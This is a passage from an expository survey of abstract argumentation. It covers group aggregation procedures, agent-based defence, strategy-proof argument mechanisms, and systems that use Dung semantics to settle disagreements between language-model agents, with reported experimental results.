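A group of only agents 1 and 2 must reject k, because both agents do. That requires the group to accept c or d. But c and d each have one vote for in and one for out, so the group must give them the same label. It can't accept both, because they attack each other, so no rule meets all four demands. The published version of the 2014 paper, *Judgement aggregation in multi-agent argumentation*, proves several more general impossibility results.

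### Verdicts that every member can defend

Caminada and Pigozzi give up the second and fourth demands. They want every member to be able to defend the group's decision in public without arguing against their own opinion. They describe three procedures, each in the form of a meeting.

In the *skeptical* procedure, the group initially accepts an argument if everyone accepts it, rejects it if everyone rejects it, and otherwise abstains. The chair then withdraws every verdict that the group's other verdicts do not justify. Accepting an argument is unjustified if the group has not rejected all of its attackers, and rejecting an argument is unjustified if the group has accepted none of its attackers. Each withdrawal can undermine other verdicts, so the chair repeats this step until nothing changes.

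The *credulous* procedure requires less agreement in its first round. The group accepts an argument if at least one member accepts it and nobody rejects it, and rejects an argument if at least one member rejects it and nobody accepts it. The chair then withdraws unjustified verdicts as before. The *super credulous* procedure adds a last round, in which the group also adopts every verdict that now follows from the others.

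The three procedures can give different results. Suppose the ferry is again left out and there are two objections to the bridge. One is the closure notice, which the news of its lapse answers. The other is that the planks are rotten, which a report of recent repairs answers. One adviser has looked only into the notice and the other only into the planks, and neither has an opinion on anything else.

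| Procedure | Group verdict |
|---|---|
| Skeptical | abstain on everything |
| Credulous | accept both answers, reject both objections, abstain on the bridge |
| Super credulous | the same, but also accept the bridge |

Neither adviser had accepted the bridge, but both can defend it without arguing against their own views. This is a sensible way to pool expertise if the advisers abstained because they had not looked into a question, but less so if one of them looked and found the evidence too weak.

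All three procedures can override a unanimous opinion. Agents 1 and 2 both reject k, the only attacker of m, so they both accept m, the argument for booking a room on the far bank. But they disagree about the route, so the group abstains on c and d, the attackers of k. Since the group accepts neither attacker, the chair has to withdraw the rejection of k and then the acceptance of m. The group therefore takes no position on booking the room, although both members want to book it. This is another case of floating acceptance, with the opinions of two agents in place of two extensions.

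Caminada and Pigozzi compare this to a court case that the economist Klaus Nehring described. A defendant owes damages only if there was a duty of care, negligence and resulting harm. Each of three judges denies a different one of these conditions, so all three reject damages, even though two of the three affirm each condition. In Nehring's view, a group should follow a unanimous view when its members share an interest in the outcome, but can override it when they share responsibility for the decision, as judges do. By that test, two travellers who will share the room should book it.

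The procedures also ignore how many members hold each position. If ninety-nine members choose the bridge and one chooses the ferry, the group abstains, just as it does with one member on each side. It abstains because every member must be able to defend the group's decision, and the hundredth member could not defend the bridge. This makes the procedures a poor choice for a group that has to act.

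Some members have no influence on the result. Suppose Gabriella shares all of Martin's opinions and has some further ones. Removing Gabriella from the group would not change the result of the skeptical procedure, and removing Martin would not change the result of the other two.

Booth, Awad and Rahwan show that the later rounds of these meetings can repair other voting methods too, so that the group always ends up with a complete labelling. For example, a group could start by giving each argument its most popular label, so ninety-nine votes for the bridge would beat one for the ferry. With one agent for each complete labelling, the group would still abstain on c, d and k. The drawback is that the group's label for an argument no longer depends only on the members' labels for that argument.

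### Who may defend an argument

Merging and voting leave Dung's definition of defence unchanged, so any accepted argument can defend any other, whoever holds them. Yu, Li and van der Torre change this in *Agent defense in abstract argumentation* (2026) by recording which agents hold each argument. Under *individual agent defence*, a set defends an argument only if a single agent holds both that argument and arguments in the set that attack all its attackers.

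In the original river example, agent 1 holds c, agent 2 holds b and d, and agent 3 holds a. Agent 1 can answer the ferry argument with c itself, but the reply to the closure notice, a, belongs to agent 3, so no set defends c. Agent 2 can defend d against c because d attacks c in return, and a needs no defence. The sets that are conflict-free and defend all their members in this sense are ∅, {a}, {d} and {a, d}. The only preferred extension is {a, d}, so the traveller takes the ferry, whereas Dung's rule leaves a tie.

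Stable semantics still gives {a, c} and {a, d}, because its definition doesn't involve defence. So a stable extension is no longer always preferred.

Yu and colleagues also define *collective agent defence*, in which several agents who hold the same argument can defend it together. Suppose Alice and Bob both want meat for dinner, and Cayrol raises two objections. Alice can answer only the first and Bob only the second, so together they defend the argument for meat.

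Yu and colleagues present agent defence as a middle way in the dispute over reinstatement, because an argument can be reinstated only if someone who holds it helps defend it. But John Horty's objections to reinstatement don't depend on who puts forward the arguments. If one person puts forward all three generalisations about Microsoft employees, individual agent defence still reinstates the conclusion that the new employee is a millionaire.

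The result also depends on which arguments are assigned to which agent. If agent 1 repeats agent 3's news, agent 1 holds a too, and the tie returns. The tie also returns if the traveller treats agents 1 and 3 as one agent, although their arguments do not conflict. An agent therefore has a reason to claim every useful argument it hears. Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *A Principle-based Analysis of Abstract Agent Argumentation Semantics*, mention that members of a coalition could be allowed to defend one another's arguments, which would make such claims unnecessary. Agent defence suits settings such as a trial, where each party has to make its own case. It suits the traveller less well, because the lapse of the notice counts in favour of the bridge whoever reports it.

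Yu and colleagues compare agent defence with three other ways of taking agents into account:

- **Social semantics** treats an argument as stronger if more agents hold it.
- **Agent reduction** evaluates the graph from each agent's point of view, on the assumption that agents prefer their own arguments. It then combines either the resulting extensions or the resulting graphs.
- **Agent filtering** removes arguments that no agent holds, or attacks between arguments that no single agent holds together.

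Social semantics and agent reduction both use preferences, which can cancel, reverse or preserve an attack on a stronger argument. The table covers the case where they cancel it.

| Semantics | Preferred extensions at the river |
|---|---|
| Dung | {a, c}, {a, d} |
| Individual agent defence | {a, d} |
| Social | {a, c}, {a, d} |
| Agent reduction, combining extensions | {a, c}, {a, d}, {a, b, d} |
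| Agent reduction, combining graphs | {a, c}, {a, d} |
| Filtering out arguments that no agent holds | {a, c}, {a, d} |
| Filtering out attacks that no agent holds | {a, b, c, d} |

Social semantics changes nothing here because each argument has one holder. If a second agent recommends the bridge, c becomes the strongest argument, and {a, c} is the only preferred extension. But if three agents repeat the closure notice, b outranks a, so a's attack on b fails, and the traveller again accepts both that the notice has lapsed and that it closes the bridge. Counting holders makes sense when they have reached the same view independently, but not when they have all read the same notice.

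Under agent reduction, agent 2 ignores the attack on b and accepts {a, b, d}. Combining the graphs corrects this bias, because agents 1 and 3 keep the arrow from a to b. In this example each arrow is kept by at least one agent, so the combined graph is the same as the original.

In the last row, no agent holds both arguments in any attack, so every attack disappears. The traveller then takes both routes, which is absurd. Yu and colleagues instead intend this filter to check whether each agent's arguments are coherent before the agents interact.

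### Keeping quiet

All these methods assume that agents put forward the arguments they have, but an agent who cares about the result may hold some back. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) was the first paper to apply mechanism design to this problem. Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested people still produce a good outcome. In the paper's procedure, all agents hand in a set of arguments at the same time, and a judge accepts the grounded extension of the resulting graph. The procedure is *strategy-proof* if no agent can do better than by handing in all its arguments, whatever the others do.

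It isn't always strategy-proof. Suppose agent 3 owns the ferry, and therefore holds d as well as a and wants the traveller to accept d. Agents 1 and 2 hand in all their arguments.

| Agent 3 hands in | Grounded extension | Status of the ferry argument |
|---|---|---|
| a and d | {a} | undecided |
| d only | {b, d} | accepted |

By keeping quiet about the lapsed notice, agent 3 leaves b unanswered. The notice then defeats the bridge, and the ferry wins.

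Whether an agent benefits from such an omission depends on what it wants. Rahwan and Larson assume that each agent wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible. Agent 3 would then gain nothing, since one of its arguments is accepted either way. They prove that the procedure is strategy-proof for such agents if no agent holds two arguments where one attacks the other, directly or through a chain of an odd number of arrows.

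Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, consider the more common case in which each agent cares about a single *focal* argument, as the ferry owner does. They prove that the procedure is strategy-proof if no agent holds an argument that directly or indirectly attacks its own focal argument. The proof has two steps:

1. Adding an argument to a graph can push another argument out of the grounded extension only if the new argument directly or indirectly attacks it.
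2. If none of an agent's arguments attacks the focal argument in this way, the agent can hand them in one at a time, and no addition can make the focal argument lose. Handing in everything is therefore at least as good as holding anything back.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose agent 3 also has an unanswerable argument that the traveller can't afford the bridge toll. This argument defeats c whether or not the notice has lapsed, so agent 3 loses nothing by mentioning a.

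The condition is easy to check on a drawing, but an agent may find it hard to check alone. The path from a to d runs through arguments that belong to agents 1 and 2, so agent 3 has to anticipate what they might bring up. Rahwan and colleagues say that the others have shown an agent in this position to be contradicting itself, which is too harsh on the ferry owner, since the notice can have lapsed even if the ferry is the better choice. The owner knows something that helps a competitor, and the procedure gives no reward for revealing it. A practical remedy is to ensure that someone with the opposite interest also has the information. If agent 1 knew that the notice had lapsed, agent 1 would point it out, and agent 3 would gain nothing by staying silent.

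Agents can also invent arguments. Rahwan and colleagues first assume that a verifier would catch this, as a court punishes perjury, and then drop the assumption. Without a verifier, agent 1 could falsely claim that the ferry is not running today. If agent 3 has reported that the notice lapsed, the grounded extension then contains the bridge. The invented argument helps because it attacks the only remaining attacker of c, so the path from it to c has two arrows. An invented argument can help an agent's focal argument only if some path from the first to the second has an even number of arrows.

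Preferred semantics is harder to protect against manipulation, because a judge who finds several extensions has to choose one. Pan, Larson and Rahwan, in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, show that in general no strategy-proof procedure can make this choice without bias. Suppose, for example, that the judge picks one of the preferred extensions at random, with equal chances. With one argument for the bridge and one for the ferry, each route has a ½ chance. If somebody splits the ferry argument into "take the morning ferry" and "take the evening ferry", which exclude each other and the bridge, there are three preferred extensions and the ferry's chance rises to ⅔. An agent who knows about the evening ferry but prefers the bridge then has a reason not to mention it.

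## Settling disagreements between language-model agents

Language models can write arguments, so a developer can give several of them different roles, let them argue about a question, and use Dung's theory to settle it. The usual design has three steps:

1. Language models write arguments for and against the possible answers.
2. A model or a fixed rule marks which arguments attack which.
3. An ordinary program computes an extension, which determines the decision.

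If the three advisers at the river were language models, they would write arguments a, b, c and d, a model would draw the four attack arrows, and the program would return {a} under grounded semantics. The last step uses no language model, so the same graph always gives the same result. For every rejected argument, the program can show the accepted argument that attacks it. A user who disagrees with an attack can delete its arrow and run the program again.

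### Votes and judges

The simplest alternative is a majority vote. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a large majority is almost certainly right. But models that share training data and prompts often make the same mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes how a majority can then agree on a wrong answer and outvote the few agents that have the right one. Letting the agents debate before voting may not help much. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) cites a NeurIPS 2025 analysis that attributed most of the gains from debate to the voting alone.

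The other common choice is a model that acts as judge. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), a separate model reads each objection with its rebuttal and rules that the objection stands, that the rebuttal succeeds, or that the matter is unresolved. Unlike a solver, such a judge can dismiss a silly objection. But long debates are harder to judge. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared four models' rankings of arguments with those a formal semantics computed from the full graph. The rankings agreed moderately well overall, but much less on the first two acts of *12 Angry Men*, which contain, respectively, four and three times as many arguments as the last. Wang, Li and colleagues add in *Can LLMs Really Judge?* that growing context and a drift towards the majority obscure a model's own judgement.

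### Negotiating software requirements

Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ArgRE*, apply the three-step design to software requirements, the list of things a planned system must do. Five agents argue for safety, efficiency, low energy use, security and privacy, and legal and ethical responsibility. All run on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They negotiate in pairs for up to three rounds, and a model then sorts their statements into proposals, critiques and refinements. Three rules supply the attacks:

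- A critique attacks the proposal it criticises.
- A refinement attacks the earlier proposal it replaces.
- A refinement attacks the critique it answers.

A model can add attacks between arguments from different negotiations, but only with a confidence of at least 0.85. In the main experiments, no such attack reached that level.

Cheng and colleagues tested ArgRE on five projects, including a self-driving car's perception system and a cash machine. They compared it with two earlier multi-agent systems, MARE and iReDev, and with a version of ArgRE that merges proposals by priority weights instead of solving a graph.

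| | MARE | iReDev | ArgRE without the graph | ArgRE with grounded semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of final to initial requirements | 89.0% | 92.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Regulatory clauses covered | 47.6% | 47.8% | 98.2% | 84.7% |
| Rating of the justification, 1 to 5 | – | – | 3.07 | 4.32 |

The formal step helped most with explanation. Three raters compared 21 requirements from three of the projects and clearly preferred the justifications from ArgRE. However, they saw the graph and a written trace for ArgRE, and only the final list of requirements for the other version. The result shows that an explanation is better than none, and a paragraph written by the model might have scored as well. The raters agreed only weakly with one another. On average, ArgRE could trace 40.9% of the accepted requirements all the way back to an original proposal.

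The formal step reduced coverage of the regulations by 13.5 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of this loss to proposals that a refinement replaced. Rejecting the old proposal also removes any part of it that met a regulation, unless the new proposal repeats that part. The same thing happened in the river example when a modeller merged the ferry's price with the closure notice, and refuting the notice also removed the price.

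The choice of semantics made no difference in these experiments because the rules produced graphs without cycles. Cheng and colleagues then added a round in which agents from different negotiations criticised each other's proposals, which created mutual attacks. Grounded semantics accepted 9.6 arguments on average and covered 78.3% of the regulatory clauses. Preferred semantics, with priority weights to choose among extensions, accepted 13.4 and covered 86.2%. In the car project, a design for fast processing conflicted with a limit on power use. Grounded semantics accepted neither, and the gap was flagged for a person, whereas preferred semantics kept the fast design.

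Cheng and colleagues recommend grounded semantics for safety-critical systems. As with the report of smoke, this choice is cautious only if someone acts on the flag.

*Rashomon Memory* (2026) makes more use of an empty grounded extension. An agent stores its memories from several perspectives, such as risk management and relationship strategy, and the perspectives attack one another's answers to a question. If there are no attacks, the agent combines all the answers. If one perspective defeats the rest, the agent uses its answer. If all of them attack one another, the grounded extension is empty and the agent reports the conflict. The method depends on selective attacks, because a model that objects to everything leaves every question undecided. The paper leaves open whether models reliably follow the instruction to be selective.

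### Sorting conflicting evidence

In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) test grounded semantics on fact-checking. Their method, Qlt-Arg, treats each of five or ten passages retrieved for a claim as an argument. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash marks which passages contradict each other. Jev, a model that returns scores instead of text, rates each passage's credibility, and the more credible passage in each contradictory pair attacks the other. Attacks always go from higher to lower credibility, so the graph has no cycles and all four of Dung's semantics give the same result. Grounded semantics is the natural choice because it is the easiest to compute.

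DeepSeek-V4-Flash gives the final answer after reading all the passages, their scores and the list of accepted ones, so the extension informs the answer but doesn't determine it. One question was whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole through a man's esophagus. A headline described a burn, but the body of the same report attributed the hole to a tear caused by vomiting. Jev rated the body 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the body attacked the headline. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "yes" when given only the passages, but correctly answered "no" when also given the scores and the list of accepted passages.

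The table gives the accuracy on three sets of questions.

| Questions | Passages | Passages alone | Qlt-Arg on every question | Qlt-Arg only if it rejects a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONFACT | 5 | 76.92% | 79.05% | 77.09% |
| CONFACT | 10 | 78.23% | 80.33% | 78.40% |
| AVeriTeC | 5 | 76.50% | 75.88% | 78.00% |
| AVeriTeC | 10 | 78.00% | 77.89% | 80.50% |
| DeepFact-Bench | 5 | 84.42% | 81.00% | 87.50% |
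| DeepFact-Bench | 10 | 83.00% | 82.00% | 84.00% |

Using Qlt-Arg on every question helped only on CONFACT. Using it only on questions where it rejects a passage helped in all six rows, but Han and colleagues added this restriction after analysing results on the same questions, so the gains may be overstated.

With ten passages, the grounded extension contained every passage for 73% of the CONFACT questions, 82% of the AVeriTeC questions and 94% of the DeepFact-Bench questions. The grounded extension is conflict-free, so it can contain every passage only if no passage attacks another, and the solver had no conflicts to resolve on these questions. Attacks between passages therefore cannot explain most of the gain on CONFACT, because most of it came from these questions. Leaving them out cuts the gain from about 2 points to 0.17.

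An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, supports the same conclusion. The list of accepted passages helped only when the model also had the credibility scores. On CONFACT with ten passages, the model scored 78.23% with neither, 78.52% with the scores alone, 76.72% with the list alone and 80.33% with both.

The rule for drawing arrows also fails when two contradictory passages have equal scores. Neither attacks the other, so a reasoner may accept both. Ignoring an attack because its target is stronger causes the same problem.

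### Numbers in place of in and out

Other systems give each argument a strength from 0 to 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, ask a model for arguments for and against a claim, and optionally for arguments about those arguments. The model also rates each argument, which gives its base score v₀. A formula then works upwards from the last arguments to the claim:

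- The combined force of attackers with strengths v₁, …, vₙ is A = 1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₙ), and the combined force S of the supporters follows the same formula.
- If A is greater than S, the strength is v₀ − v₀(A − S).
- Otherwise, the strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀)(S − A).

The claim counts as true if its final strength is above 0.5.

Suppose a, b and c at the river have base scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and there is no ferry. The attack from a reduces b to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08, and b reduces c to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.644. Without a, c would fall to 0.14. Under Dung's semantics, b is out and c recovers completely, but here b's remaining score still weakens c slightly. The method also requires the arguments to form a tree, so it cannot represent two options that attack each other. Freedman and colleagues would instead score each route as a separate claim. That can break the tie between the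 bridge and the ferry, but only because the model's ratings favour one of them.

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 true-or-false claims. It was about as accurate as asking the model directly or asking it to reason step by step. On medical claims, GPT-4o scored 85% when asked directly and 83% when the claim's base score was the model's own estimate. It scored 74% when the base score was a neutral 0.5, so the answer depended only on the arguments.

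The main benefit is that a user can correct the reasoning. In one example, lowering the rating of a fallacious objection from 0.9 to 0.5 changed the verdict from "false" to "true", which was correct. Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never weakens the claim.

The result still depends on the scores. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, found that asking the model directly for a score worked better than considerably more complex methods. Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, instead hold tournaments in which a judge model compares arguments two at a time. *MArgE* (2025) merges argument trees from several models and reports higher accuracy than either single models, including GPT-4o mini, or unstructured debate between models.

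Han and colleagues adapted the numerical approach to predicting the outcomes of real debates, court cases and discussions about deleting Wikipedia articles. In their method, Qnt-Arg, each agent takes the perspective of one speaker. The root claim starts from a direct estimate by Perplexity Decider, another model that returns scores. The table gives each method's accuracy over 2,186 questions, with two layers of arguments for methods that use them.

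| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Freedman and colleagues' method | 64.64% |
| Vote among the generated speakers | 71.82% |
| Model judge that reads the arguments | 73.92% |
| Direct answer from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.38% |
| Qnt-Arg with a neutral starting score | 74.75% |
| Model judge that reads the arguments, arrows and scores | 75.07% |
| Qlt-Arg, with grounded semantics | 75.39% |
| Majority of five answers | 76.44% |
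| Direct answer from Perplexity Decider | 76.99% |
| Qnt-Arg | 78.41% |

The formula clearly beat a model judge given the same graph and scores, which is the best evidence in these studies for leaving the last step to a program. It also beat grounded semantics, perhaps because the more persuasive side usually wins a debate, even if it hasn't answered every argument. But Qnt-Arg did worse than Perplexity Decider alone when it started from a neutral score, so the arguments mostly adjust a good first guess. They helped most when that guess was uncertain. When Perplexity Decider was at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

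### Models as solvers

A developer could have a language model compute the extension instead of using a separate program. In *Argumentation Computation with Large Language Models*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of argumentation frameworks with detailed explanations of how to compute their extensions. They then trained models on two extension-computing tasks. Without this training, models struggled to compute extensions accurately, even when prompted to reason step by step. *Parameterized argumentation based reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that even models designed for reasoning made mistakes as argumentation tasks became more complex.

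Newer models would probably do better, and a model that can run code can call a solver itself. The stronger reason to use a solver is that its verdict is repeatable and can come with a certificate.

### Wrong and missing arrows

The studies' own examples point to the construction of the graph as the main source of failure. In the car project that Cheng and colleagues use to illustrate ArgRE, the negotiation went as follows:

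- p₁: The safety agent proposes 500 milliseconds for combining the sensor data.
- q₁: The efficiency agent objects that only 30 milliseconds are available.
- p₂: The safety agent proposes a fast check within 30 milliseconds and a slower one for anomalies.
- q₂: The efficiency agent demands that the slow check run separately and that there be a fallback.
- p₃: The safety agent proposes a final design that meets these demands.
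- r: The efficiency agent accepts it.

The attacks are q₁ → p₁, p₂ → p₁, p₂ → q₁, q₂ → p₂, p₃ → p₂, p₃ → q₂ and r → q₁. Nothing attacks p₃ or r, so both are in, and p₂, q₁ and q₂ are out. Both attackers of p₁ are then out, so p₁ is in. The grounded extension is {p₁, p₃, r}, so the 500-millisecond proposal that the agents had abandoned is accepted again.

Cheng and colleagues defend this result by saying that p₁ records the original aim and that a later step merges it into p₃. But the caption to their drawing of the graph lists only p₃ and r as accepted. The graph lacks an arrow from p₃ to p₁, although p₃ replaces p₁ just as much as it replaces p₂. With that arrow, p₁ would be out. The solver gave the correct result for the graph it received, as it did when a modeller left out the arrow from a to b in the river example.

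Asking a model to find more attacks risks adding false ones. When Cheng and colleagues lowered the required confidence to 0.5, the model added 18 attacks to the car project, but they did not check how many were genuine. Missing and false attacks matter most where attacks are rare, as in the risk reports that *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) turns into graphs with one attack for every twelve supports.

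A second model can review the graph, but it makes mistakes of its own. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) inserted defects such as duplicate labels and circular support into human-drawn graphs of 112 short texts. Gemini 3.7 Flash found nearly all of the defects, but it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and on 6.2% of them its verdict changed between identical requests. It objected more often to graphs with undercutting attacks, sometimes because it mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it.

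An ordinary program found every inserted defect in about a millisecond, with no false alarms. But it checks only the form of a graph, and none of the defects was a wrong attack between two properly formed arguments. Bąba and Chudziak therefore suggest that a reviewer also recheck a text's graph if the solver marks the text's main claim as defeated or undecided.

A solver cannot go further than that, because it has no access to the text. By the language independence principle, it must give the same answer for a correct graph and a mistaken one with the same arrows. A certificate has the same limit, since it proves only that the verdict follows from the graph.

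The solver can still help a reviewer choose which arrows to check. In the river example, removing a → b, c → d or d → c changes the grounded extension, while removing b → c does not, so the first three arrows deserve the closest check. The program can also test for missing arrows by adding each possible one in turn. There are 12 of these in the river example and nearly 10,000 in a sparse graph of 100 arguments, which is manageable under grounded semantics. Someone still has to read the arguments to decide whether each arrow that changes the result belongs in the graph.
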